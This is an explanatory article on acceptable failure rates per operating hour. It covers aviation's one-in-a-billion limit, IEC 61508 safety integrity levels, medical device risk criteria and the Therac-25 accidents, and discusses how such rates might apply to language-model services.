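# Acceptable failure rates per operating hour for autonomous systems and general-purpose AI services

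## What a failure rate per operating hour measures

An acceptable failure rate is a limit on how often a machine may fail, in some stated way, for each hour it operates. Regulators need such limits because every machine fails sometimes, and someone has to decide how often is too often to let it run. Aviation has used numerical limits for decades, and allows the worst failures of an airliner's systems about once in a billion flight hours. Medical device makers set their own limits and must justify them. European law contains a per-hour figure for driverless vehicles. There is no accepted figure for general-purpose AI services, such as chatbots and the software agents built on the same models.

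A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use, counted in hours, miles, flights or tasks. Severity is how much harm a failure does. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer works as intended. It defines a "failure condition" as the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, whatever mix of broken parts and human errors caused it. The numerical limits apply to failure conditions, so a pump may break fairly often if two others can do its work.

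A rate that pools failures of different severity is nearly useless. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and notes that most failures of AI agents are benign while a few are catastrophic. Suppose a chatbot gives a thousand clumsy answers a day and lethal dosing advice once a year. Clumsy answers make up almost all of its failures, so an engineer could halve the overall rate without fixing the dosing error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how aviation, nuclear power and other industries with long experience of dangerous machinery set separate target probabilities for catastrophic failures for this reason.

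### The constant-rate model

The simplest model treats a machine as equally likely to fail in any hour, whatever its age. Call the rate λ (failures per hour) and the operating time T (hours). The expected number of failures is then λT. The chance of at least one failure is

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

This follows from dividing the time T into n short slices, each with a failure chance of λT/n. The machine survives all of them with probability (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get shorter. The chance that it fails at least once is therefore 1 − exp(−λT).

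At a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, the expected number of failures over 100 hours is 0.001, and the chance of a failure is also about 0.001. Over 100,000 hours the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one failure is only 63%, because some machines fail twice or more and others not at all. Over 300,000 hours the expected number is 3 and the chance is 95%. The expected number is exactly λT, the failure rate multiplied by the hours of operation, and engineers often use λT to approximate the probability as well. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft guide to judging defects in airliners already in service, warns that this approximation becomes very inaccurate once λT nears 1.

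Some parts fail at a rate that changes with age. The handbook separates parts that tend to fail early in life, parts that fail regardless of age, and parts that wear out. It generally models wear-out with the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate at age t is proportional to t raised to the power β − 1. The rate is constant when β is 1. The handbook gives β as 4 for fatigue cracks in aluminum, so the rate grows with the cube of age, and an airframe twice as old is eight times as likely to crack in the next hour. A single per-hour figure for such a part is an average over its life, so it overstates the rate early in the part's life and understates it later.

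### One machine and a whole fleet

Individual risk is the chance per hour that one exposed person is killed or seriously harmed. Fleet risk is the expected number of harmful events across all units over some period. They come from the same failure rate and can point in opposite directions, as some invented numbers show:

| Fleet | Fatal failures per hour | Fleet hours a year | Expected fatal failures a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
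|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine | 1 in 10 million | 3,000 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 machines | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 machines | 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 30 | nearly 100% |
| 5 prototypes | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

On average, the owner of a single machine would wait more than 3,000 years for a fatal failure, while the operator of 100,000 identical machines would have one every twelve days. Each rider's risk per hour is the same in both cases. The operator of the five prototypes would expect only one fatal failure in twenty years, which can look tolerable even though every person aboard runs a hundred times that hourly risk.

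For this reason, the FAA handbook has separate guidelines for individual risk and fleet risk. An analyst calculates individual risk by multiplying the frequency of the defect by the chance that it leads to an accident and the chance that such an accident kills a given occupant. The fleet risk calculation also includes the number of airplanes, the hours each flies per day, the days remaining and, for larger aircraft, the number of people aboard.

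The same contrast appears in the verbal scale in the FAA guidance. The regulator does not expect a "remote" failure condition to occur in the life of each airplane of a type, though it may occur several times across many of them. An "extremely improbable" one should not occur in the combined life of all airplanes of the type. The aim is therefore to limit failures across the fleet, and a per-hour rate helps with that only if someone can roughly estimate how large the fleet will grow. For software services, that is hard to estimate in advance. A service with ten million people connected at once would accumulate ten million hours of use every hour. At the rate in the first row of the table, it would have a fatal failure about once an hour.

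An average can also hide hours that are much riskier than the rest. The FAA defines its average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of occurrences over the lives of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total hours. A flight that departs with a broken backup system may be far more dangerous than average. Under the TARAM handbook, analysts therefore calculate individual risk for the more dangerous flights, but only if at least ten real future flights are likely to meet the same combination of conditions. This threshold keeps them from basing the figure on a worst case that will never occur.

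### Hours, miles, demands and tasks

Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures per flight hour, although passengers fly to cover distance. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, an essay on those rules, explains that the hourly rate is a good stand-in for deaths per passenger mile, the quantity worth limiting. Let c be the expected number of catastrophic failures per flight, τ the flight's length in hours, V the speed and k the number of passengers. Deaths per hour are kc/τ and passenger miles per hour are kV, so deaths per passenger mile are c/(Vτ), which does not depend on the number of passengers. Because large jets all average roughly 500 miles per hour, deaths per passenger mile are roughly proportional to c/τ, the failure rate per flight hour.

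Operating hours are a poor substitute for distance on roads because speed varies so much. A vehicle that crashes once in a million hours crashes once in 60 million miles at 60 miles per hour, but once in 15 million miles at 15. An operator that moved its cars from highways to congested streets could therefore report a quarter as many crashes per hour with no change in crashes per mile. Rates per mile don't count time spent stationary, even though a driverless car stalled in a live traffic lane endangers everyone behind it. Some failures depend on neither operating hours nor distance. The FAA handbook advises choosing the unit that best fits the failure history, such as flights for metal fatigue and calendar time for corrosion.

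A further unit is the demand, meaning one occasion on which a safety function has to act. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses both hours and demands. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), with level 4 the strictest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university course text, gives the two scales, and the training slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) add the matching reductions in risk:

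| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (function in constant use, or needed at least once a year) | Chance of failure per demand (function needed less than once a year) | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
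| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |

A controller that steers a moving machine is dangerous as soon as it fails, so its hourly failure rate matters most. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant may sit idle for years, and a fault in it hurts nobody until the pressure rises, so the relevant measure is the chance that the valve is broken when it is needed. Lundteigen connects the two measures by multiplying the rate of demands by the chance of failure per demand to get the rate of hazardous events. With one demand a year, a valve that fails one time in 200 leads to one hazardous event in 200 years. The same calculation shows that the SIL 1 limits on the two scales nearly match. The upper limit per demand is a 10% chance of failure, which at one demand every 8,760 hours gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ hazardous events per hour, almost exactly the upper limit on the hourly scale.

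A per-demand figure misleads when demands are more frequent than assumed, because accidents increase even if the valve is just as reliable. The figure also depends on how often the part is inspected. If a hidden fault arises at rate λ and inspectors check for it every T hours, the part is broken about λT/2 of the time on average. At one fault per million hours, a yearly check gives a 0.0044 chance of failure on demand, which is in the SIL 2 band. With the same hardware, a monthly check gives 0.00037, which is in the SIL 3 band.

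*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists failure rates per task, conversation, response, token (a fragment of text) and hour for the models behind chatbots, and stresses that different kinds of failure measure are not interchangeable. A rate per hour depends heavily on how often the model is used. If a model fails once in 10,000 responses, a person who sends 20 requests an hour meets a failure about every 500 hours, while a program that sends 2,000 an hour meets one about every five hours. A rate per task depends on task length. If each step fails one time in 1,000, independently of the others, a ten-step task fails about 1% of the time and a thousand-step task about 63%. Steps in a conversation are seldom independent, though, because earlier answers shape later requests. The assessor also has to decide where a task ends and, in Zhao's example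 of a billing dispute, whether handing the customer to a human counts as a failure.

### Random failures and design errors

Hardware often fails at random. A contact corrodes or radiation disrupts a circuit, and identical parts used in the same way fail at different times, so engineers can estimate a rate from past failures. A systematic failure comes from an error in the design and recurs whenever its trigger appears. Replacing the part with an identical one fixes a random failure but not a systematic one, because the new part has the same design. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 describes a systematic failure as having a "certain cause that can only be eliminated by a change of the design".

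Software failures are systematic, and so are most failures of trained models. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) concludes that methods based on random hardware failures do not suit software or trained models. She argues that measuring software safety this way is technically infeasible and would not uncover the design problems that cause the harm.

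Established practice partly supports her. The FAA does not count a design mistake as a failure, although it may cause one. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the agency instead accepts "development assurance", which is a set of planned checks on the requirements, design and implementation that become more rigorous as the possible harm grows. Lundteigen notes that the IEC 61508 figures do not cover every type of failure. The safety integrity levels therefore include requirements for how engineers work as well as numerical bands. When a maker certifies a software-driven function at 10⁻⁸ per hour, the number comes mainly from a calculation about hardware, and nobody has confirmed by measurement that the software fails that rarely.

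Still, a failure rate for software can have a definite meaning. As Zhao explains, a fixed program always responds the same way to a given input in the same state, so the assessor is uncertain about which inputs trigger a failure and which inputs will arrive. The probability distribution of inputs in actual use is called the operational profile. The chance of failure on the next input is the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that trigger a failure. The failure rate therefore measures how often those inputs occur in use.

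If a delivery robot's software misreads one unusual type of street crossing, its failure rate depends on how often it meets that type. In a town where it meets 20 crossings an hour and one in 1,000 is of that type, it fails once in 50 hours on average, while in a town with no such crossings it never fails this way. The FAA handbook uses the same reasoning for a design error present in every airplane of a fleet. Because the error is always there, the analyst uses the frequency of some other event in the chain that leads to the accident.

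A software failure rate therefore depends on both the program and how people use it. This point is central to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which cites two reading-comprehension tests on which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, about 13% of the answers would be wrong. If the proportions were reversed, about 41% would be wrong.

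Counting bugs can't replace measuring the failure rate, because some bugs cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year on one machine, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Across a fleet of 10,000 machines, the same hundred faults would cause 200 failures a year.

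Trained models make the trigger harder to pin down. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Zhao also cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to a prompt's format that kept its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. Each request therefore has its own probability of failure, whereas in ordinary software it would either fail or not. Khlaaf's objection is strongest here, because an overall rate gives an engineer little idea of what to repair. But a regulator deciding whether a service may run still needs to know how often it fails. Zhao makes much the same distinction between testing to find faults and testing to decide on acceptance.

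Shared design errors also violate the fleet calculation's assumption that units fail independently. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles run the same software and average three serious failures a year. They might have three separate accidents in a typical year, or a single trigger, such as a faulty map update, might reach the whole fleet once in ten years and cause thirty failures in a day. In the second case, λ in the formula must count triggers rather than failed vehicles, and the chance of any failure in a given year drops from 95% to under 10%, although the average is the same.

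## How aviation arrived at one in a billion per flight hour

To certify early airliners, engineers had to show that the airplane would survive the failure of any one part on any flight, however unlikely that failure was. As later designs relied on interconnected systems for more vital functions, more combinations of faults became dangerous. In 1982 the FAA added numerical limits to help manufacturers judge which combinations were rare enough to accept. The current limits appear in the 2024 guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B).

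### The severity ladder

The FAA grades each failure condition by its effect on the airplane, its pilots and everyone else at risk. The more severe the effect, the lower the permitted rate. The last column of the table assumes an airplane that flies 3,000 hours a year and fails exactly as often as the limit allows.

| Class | Effect | Verbal limit | Limit per flight hour | Average wait for one airplane |
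|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, or some physical discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ | 4 months |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew; physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | 33 years |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the pilots | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | 3,300 years |
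| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | 330,000 years |

Faults that don't affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, have no failure-rate limit. For minor conditions, the FAA gives a figure but doesn't require a calculation. The other limits are order-of-magnitude figures. A manufacturer can exceed the limit for major conditions by a factor of two, and the limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions by a factor of three, because data on component failures are seldom precise enough for a closer comparison.

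The class assigned to a failure condition determines its permitted rate, and that class can depend on what the maker assumes about the pilots. The FAA lets a maker rely on the crew to contain a failure if they would recognize the warning and the extra workload is not excessive. The analyst then assumes the crew responds successfully, because the FAA does not think it feasible to estimate the probability of pilot error. If that assumption moves a condition from catastrophic to major, the permitted rate rises 10,000-fold. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react to a malfunctioning flight-control function on the 737 MAX proved wrong in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. A 2020 act of Congress led the FAA to ask makers for clearer records of failure modes and pilot response times.

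### The Concorde calculation

The figure for catastrophic failures comes from British regulators, who began working it out in the 1960s for the supersonic airliner Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the airplane's systems caused 10% of them. Severe accidents caused by systems should therefore happen less than once in 10 million flight hours.

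10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, for all catastrophic system failures together

The Concorde standard set only a total for the whole airplane, which proved awkward to use. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an earlier European guidance text, explains that nobody can tell whether an airplane meets such a target until engineers have analyzed all its systems together. The British regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total.

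10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition

With a fixed share of the allowable failure rate, the team designing the brakes can work to its own limit without knowing how the engine-control team is progressing. The FAA adopted the figure of one in a billion per flight hour in 1982 and has kept it.

In *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book from the British regulator, E. Lloyd and W. Tye explained what the total of 10⁻⁷ per hour would mean in practice. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300,000 hours a year, so it would have a catastrophic system failure about once in 33 years. Lloyd and Tye considered this close to "virtually never". Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers.

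Ladkin points out that fleets have since grown far beyond that, citing 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the same hourly rate would mean a catastrophe about every three years.

### Working through an assessment

An imaginary airliner has two computer channels, either of which can move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, given the phase of flight, the weather and whether the crew would be warned. They might class the loss of one channel as a major condition, but losing both would be catastrophic because the pilots could not land safely. The engineers make these judgments early in the design, before they have any probabilities, because these classes set the limits the design must meet.

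The class also determines how much analysis the FAA expects. A review of the design and its installation is usually enough for a minor condition. For a major one, the maker can often rely on the service record of a similar system. A catastrophic condition normally requires a detailed quantitative analysis, usually a fault tree.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the failure condition and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins faults when any one of them is enough, and the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. The simplest tree for the elevators has one AND gate, whose inputs are the failures of channel A and channel B.

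Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, an average flight lasts two hours, and a test before every flight confirms that both channels work. The chance that a given channel fails during the flight is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the chance that both fail is the square of that, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by two hours gives an average probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a fifth of the limit.

Some failures matter only in one part of the flight, such as landing. For these, the FAA has the analyst divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, so that averaging over a long cruise doesn't make the risk look smaller. The agency supplies standard probabilities for outside conditions, such as 7 in a million flights for a takeoff that the crew abandons at high speed. Ordinary icing gets a probability of 1 because the airplane must be able to cope with it at any time.

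Hidden faults change the result much more. Suppose channel B is now a standby whose failure gives no warning, and mechanics test it every 500 hours. The FAA's example calculations cautiously multiply the fault rate by the full interval between tests, not half of it. The chance that the standby is already broken is then 10⁻⁵ × 500, or 1 in 200. Channel A fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the pilots lose both channels at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit of 10⁻⁹. The mechanics would have to test the standby every ten hours to meet the limit.

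Until 2024, US regulations did not stop a maker from certifying an airplane with a hidden fault that needed only one more failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) closed this gap. The maker must now show that adding another backup is impractical, that the remaining failure would occur at a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour once the hidden fault is present, and that the probability of the hidden fault being present is no more than 1 in 1,000. In one FAA example, a pair of faults has a combined probability of one in a billion but does not comply, because the probability of the hidden fault being present is 4 in 1,000. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the EU regulator EASA, contains corresponding conditions that have been in force since 2020.

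### When one fault disables both channels

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose both draw power through one connector, which fails once in 10 million hours. The connector's failure enters the fault tree through an OR gate, so the analyst adds its rate to the rate at which both channels fail independently.

| Design | Both channels fail separately | Connector fails | Total per flight hour |
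|---|---|---|---|
| Separate power supplies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | – | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Shared connector | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Shared connector, each channel ten times as reliable | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁷ |

The connector is a hundred times as reliable as either channel, yet it accounts for 99.8% of the risk, so making the channels ten times as reliable would barely reduce the total. An analyst who overlooked the connector would report a failure rate 500 times too low.

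The arithmetic includes only the connections the analyst put in, so the FAA recommends separate searches for common causes of failure. Engineers inspect each zone of the airplane for equipment that could damage its neighbors if it failed. They also trace what a bird strike, burst tire, fire, lightning strike or other outside event would disable. In a further check, they look for mistakes that affect both channels, such as errors in specification, manufacture or maintenance. Two channels from the same production line, serviced by the same mechanic on the same night, may be much less independent than they appear in the diagram.

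### Why the number is not enough

The FAA would reject the shared connector even if its maker could show that it fails only once in a trillion hours. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and the agency counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. The maker's main recourse is to argue, without using probabilities, that the failure is so physically implausible that any experienced engineer would agree it will not happen. Other regulations cover some hazards, such as burst engine rotors and cracks in the main structure.

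This rule makes the billion-hour figure more believable. Engineers can observe failures in a part that fails once in 100,000 hours, since a modest fleet will produce several a year, but not in one that fails once in a billion hours. With two channels, they can measure each channel's failure rate and multiply the rates to get the very low figure. The doubtful step is assuming that the channels fail independently, which engineers can at least inspect.

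The FAA treats the absence of a single point of failure and a calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. It applies the figures only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically, and states that the figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. A low calculated rate is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur, as Boeing found when batteries on its 787 overheated in service.

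### Software

The fault tree has no failure rate for software. The FAA instead asks for development assurance, and its guidance refers makers to DO-178C, an industry standard for airborne software. The standard has five levels, based on the severity of a possible failure. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones, and E for software with no effect on safety.

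Higher levels require more evidence. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, so that a check for whether the airplane is on the ground is tested as both true and false. At level A, where a decision combines several conditions, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If the program deploys the brakes only when the wheels are turning and the airplane's weight is on them, the testers must vary each condition while holding the other fixed.

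These checks don't produce a failure rate, so nobody can say that level A software fails 10,000 times less often than level C software. They compare the program with its requirements, so a program that correctly carries out a mistaken requirement will pass. The FAA therefore expects makers to check that the requirements themselves are complete and correct. This is hard to do for machine learning, where engineers supply examples in place of detailed requirements.

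Software also weakens the case for two channels, because one error can stop both at once if they run the same program.

### What airliners have achieved

Airliners now crash far less often than the British regulators assumed. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents in 78.3 million flight hours in 2025, or one in 26 million hours. Boeing left out the crash of Air India Flight 171 because its cause was still undetermined. Including it raises the rate to about one in 20 million. The summary lists 645 fatal accidents in 1,969 million hours since 1959, or one in 3 million.

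Other counts show similar rates. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025, including flights by propeller airliners. That is very roughly one per 13 million hours if a flight lasts as long as the average in Boeing's data. For US passenger and cargo airlines, AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) gives one per 16.3 million hours since 2001. Smaller aircraft have a much higher rate. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* puts US general aviation, which is mostly private flying, at 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2024, or about one per 139,000 hours.

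These rates cover accidents from every cause, including weather and pilot error, so they can't be compared directly with a limit on system failures. But Boeing also breaks accidents down by cause. Of 31 fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025, it attributes five mainly to failures of systems or components, two of them engine failures. The total limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would have allowed about eight catastrophic system failures for the hours flown in 2025 alone.

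The categories are rough because each accident gets one main cause, and an accident classed as loss of control in flight may have begun with a faulty sensor. But even if systems caused all six accidents in that category, the total caused by systems over the decade would be eleven.

### Was the hundred a guess?

The earlier European guidance says that regulators "arbitrarily" assumed an airliner has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions. If it really had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, the total would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, equal to the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British started with. But if each of the 1,000 occurred at a hundredth of the permitted rate, the total would be 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the target, and the assumption would overstate the risk. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without an estimate for every condition.

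The accident record suggests that the error, if there is one, has not been dangerous. The FAA argues similarly, saying it has left the figures unchanged because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. It credits that safety to fail-safe design and engineering judgment as well as the numbers. The record is therefore good evidence for the whole method but weak evidence for the 10⁻⁹ limit. If every jet had a failure condition exactly at that limit, it would have occurred only about twice in all the flight hours Boeing has counted since 1959. A limit of 10⁻⁸, with the same ban on single failures, might have produced much the same record.

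The figure also does not reflect how safe flying has become. In Boeing's data, the fatal accident rate for 2025 is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and failures of systems and engines caused 16% of fatal accidents over the past decade. If we use those values in the British calculation and still divide by 100, the limit is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, roughly sixteen times stricter. One year has too few accidents to give a precise result, but a regulator starting afresh would be unlikely to arrive at 10⁻⁹.

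Regulators have nevertheless applied the figure to new kinds of aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that EASA uses 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures in the stricter of its categories for aircraft that take off and land vertically, such as electric air taxis. The Federation makes a case for revisiting the assumptions behind the figure. The original calculation used the airliner accident rate of the 1960s, the share of accidents caused by aircraft systems, and a guess at the number of failure conditions. All three may be different for air taxis, which have hardly any accident record from which to estimate them.

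## How medical device makers set and defend their own limits

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires each maker to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so makers have no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. Senior managers must write a policy for choosing the criteria, taking account of the law, the state of the art and the concerns of patients and other stakeholders. The criteria must also cover risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

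A single acceptable failure rate could hardly suit both adhesive bandages and heart pumps. But letting makers set their own limits means two makers of similar pumps can accept different rates, so an outside reviewer has to judge each maker's criteria as well as its device.

### From a fault to a harmed patient

ISO/TR 24971, the companion guidance to ISO 14971, gives an example scale with five probability bands. The table combines those bands with an acceptance matrix that a maker of hospital infusion pumps might draw up. The "yes" and "no" entries are invented.

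| Chance of harm per infusion | Discomfort | Minor injury | Injury needing treatment | Permanent or life-threatening injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10⁻³ or more | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Probable: 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Occasional: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Remote: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Improbable: below 10⁻⁶ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

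Suppose a fault can make the pump deliver morphine too fast. The analyst first estimates P₁, the chance that a patient receives too much, and then P₂, the chance that the overdose causes a particular harm. If P₁ is 1 in 10,000 infusions and one overdose in 50 is fatal, the chance of death is

P₁ × P₂ = 10⁻⁴ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per infusion

The chance of death, 2 × 10⁻⁶, is in the "remote" band, where the matrix doesn't allow deaths. If one overdose in five causes an injury that needs treatment, the chance of that harm is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which the matrix allows. The maker has to change the pump because of the risk of death. ISO 14971 puts safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. A separate flow sensor that stops 99% of overdoses would reduce the chance of death to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

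The maker could also meet its risk limit without changing the pump. If it assumed that nurses notice overdoses sooner, so that only one in 200 is fatal, the estimated chance of death would drop to 5 × 10⁻⁷. P₂ is often a clinical judgment, and it can determine whether a risk is acceptable, just as assumptions about pilots can in aviation.

The lowest band also has no lower limit. A pump model that delivers 30 million infusions a year could kill nearly 30 patients annually, and each death would still count as "improbable". A maker with large sales needs finer bands than the example's.

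ISO 14971 does not ban catastrophic single failures outright. IEC 60601-1, the standard for electrical medical equipment, comes close to a ban by requiring equipment to stay safe after any single fault, but it also lets the maker show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Benefit to the patient

If a risk exceeds the criteria and the maker can't practicably reduce it further, ISO 14971 lets the maker argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. Airlines can't make this argument, because refusing to fly means missing a trip rather than leaving a disease untreated.

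Insulin shows how large the difference can be. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which reported in 1993, compared conventional treatment with intensive treatment, in which patients injected insulin at least three times a day or wore a pump. Patients on intensive treatment had 62 episodes of severe low blood sugar, bad enough to need another person's help, per 100 patient-years. (A patient-year is one person treated for one year.) Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the hourly rate:

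62 ÷ (100 × 8,760) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

Patients on intensive diabetes treatment had 62 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 patient-years, about 700 times the rate that aviation allows for failures that could seriously injure a few people. Patients on conventional treatment had 19, so the benefit of intensive treatment had to justify the extra 43. Intensive treatment cut the risk of developing diabetic eye damage by 76%, and it became standard care.

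A maker could misuse this argument to excuse harm it could have prevented. EU law therefore requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, even when that balance is already favorable.

ISO/TR 24971 lets makers count harm per use, per device or per hour. An hourly rate suits a pump that a patient wears all day, but it makes little sense for a scan that takes seconds. The choice also affects how strict a limit is. A limit of one death per million infusions equals 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour if each infusion lasts four hours, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ if each lasts 30 minutes.

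### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Leveson's *Medical Devices* recounts that the machine massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died of their injuries.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a far stronger one at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam could kill if it reached the patient without the target and filter in place. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that physically prevented this, but the Therac-25 relied on software.

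AECL analyzed the Therac-25 with a fault tree in 1983. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the main investigation of the machine's accidents in 1993, found that the analysis assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL justified neither number. Its analysts considered only broken hardware and random disturbances such as electrical noise. They left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them.

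The accidents came from software errors, which the manufacturer had left out of its safety analysis. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but another part of the program did not register it. Operators typed faster with practice, so they became more likely to trigger the error. In Yakima, Washington, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a loop, and the program then skipped a safety check. An operator who pressed a key at that moment could start the beam with the machine in the wrong position.

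After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. Four more patients received overdoses after AECL redesigned the switch and told users that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude.

A rough calculation shows that the fault tree's estimate was far too low. If the eleven machines in service ran for a combined 80,000 hours before the last accident, the six overdoses work out to about one per 13,000 hours. The fault tree's figure for selecting the wrong mode, read as an hourly rate, would be one per 250 million hours.

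AECL's next analysis used a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour for software, based on the machine's record. This was much closer to experience, but *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares it to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. The sidebar is less critical of AECL's decision to treat any combination of software faults as a single event, which meant the analysts didn't count on software to stop a problem it had started. A consultant who inspected the code for beam scanning and energy selection found no errors but couldn't be confident that the code was reliable. AECL added interlocks that worked independently of the computer to both functions.

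Independent hardware backups have since become less common. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson notes that software often controls those that remain.

### Assuming that software will fail

Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, a maker deciding how carefully to develop a program must assume that its probability of failure is 1, on the grounds that engineers have no agreed method for estimating how often software fails. The maker then assesses the harm a failure could cause, taking into account only safeguards outside the program. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software is in class C if the harm could be death or serious injury, and class B if it could only be a lesser injury. Software that can't cause an unacceptable risk is in class A. As in aviation, the higher-risk classes require more design and testing work.

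A systematic failure still needs a trigger, so a probability of 1 doesn't mean that the program fails every time. If the maker took it literally in the pump matrix, it would have to reject the pump. With a software overdose at the start of every infusion, a flow sensor that missed 1% of overdoses, and one death for every 50 missed, the chance of death would be 1 in 5,000 per infusion. For hazards like this, ISO/TR 24971 allows a maker to evaluate the risk on severity alone. In practice, the maker has to show that the patient has protection that doesn't depend on the software, which the Therac-25 lacked.

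### Pumps in service

Infusion pumps show how makers' judgments about acceptable failures work in practice. From 2005 to 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, and makers carried out 87 recalls. Some pumps registered one key press as two, so a dose entered as 10 could become 100.

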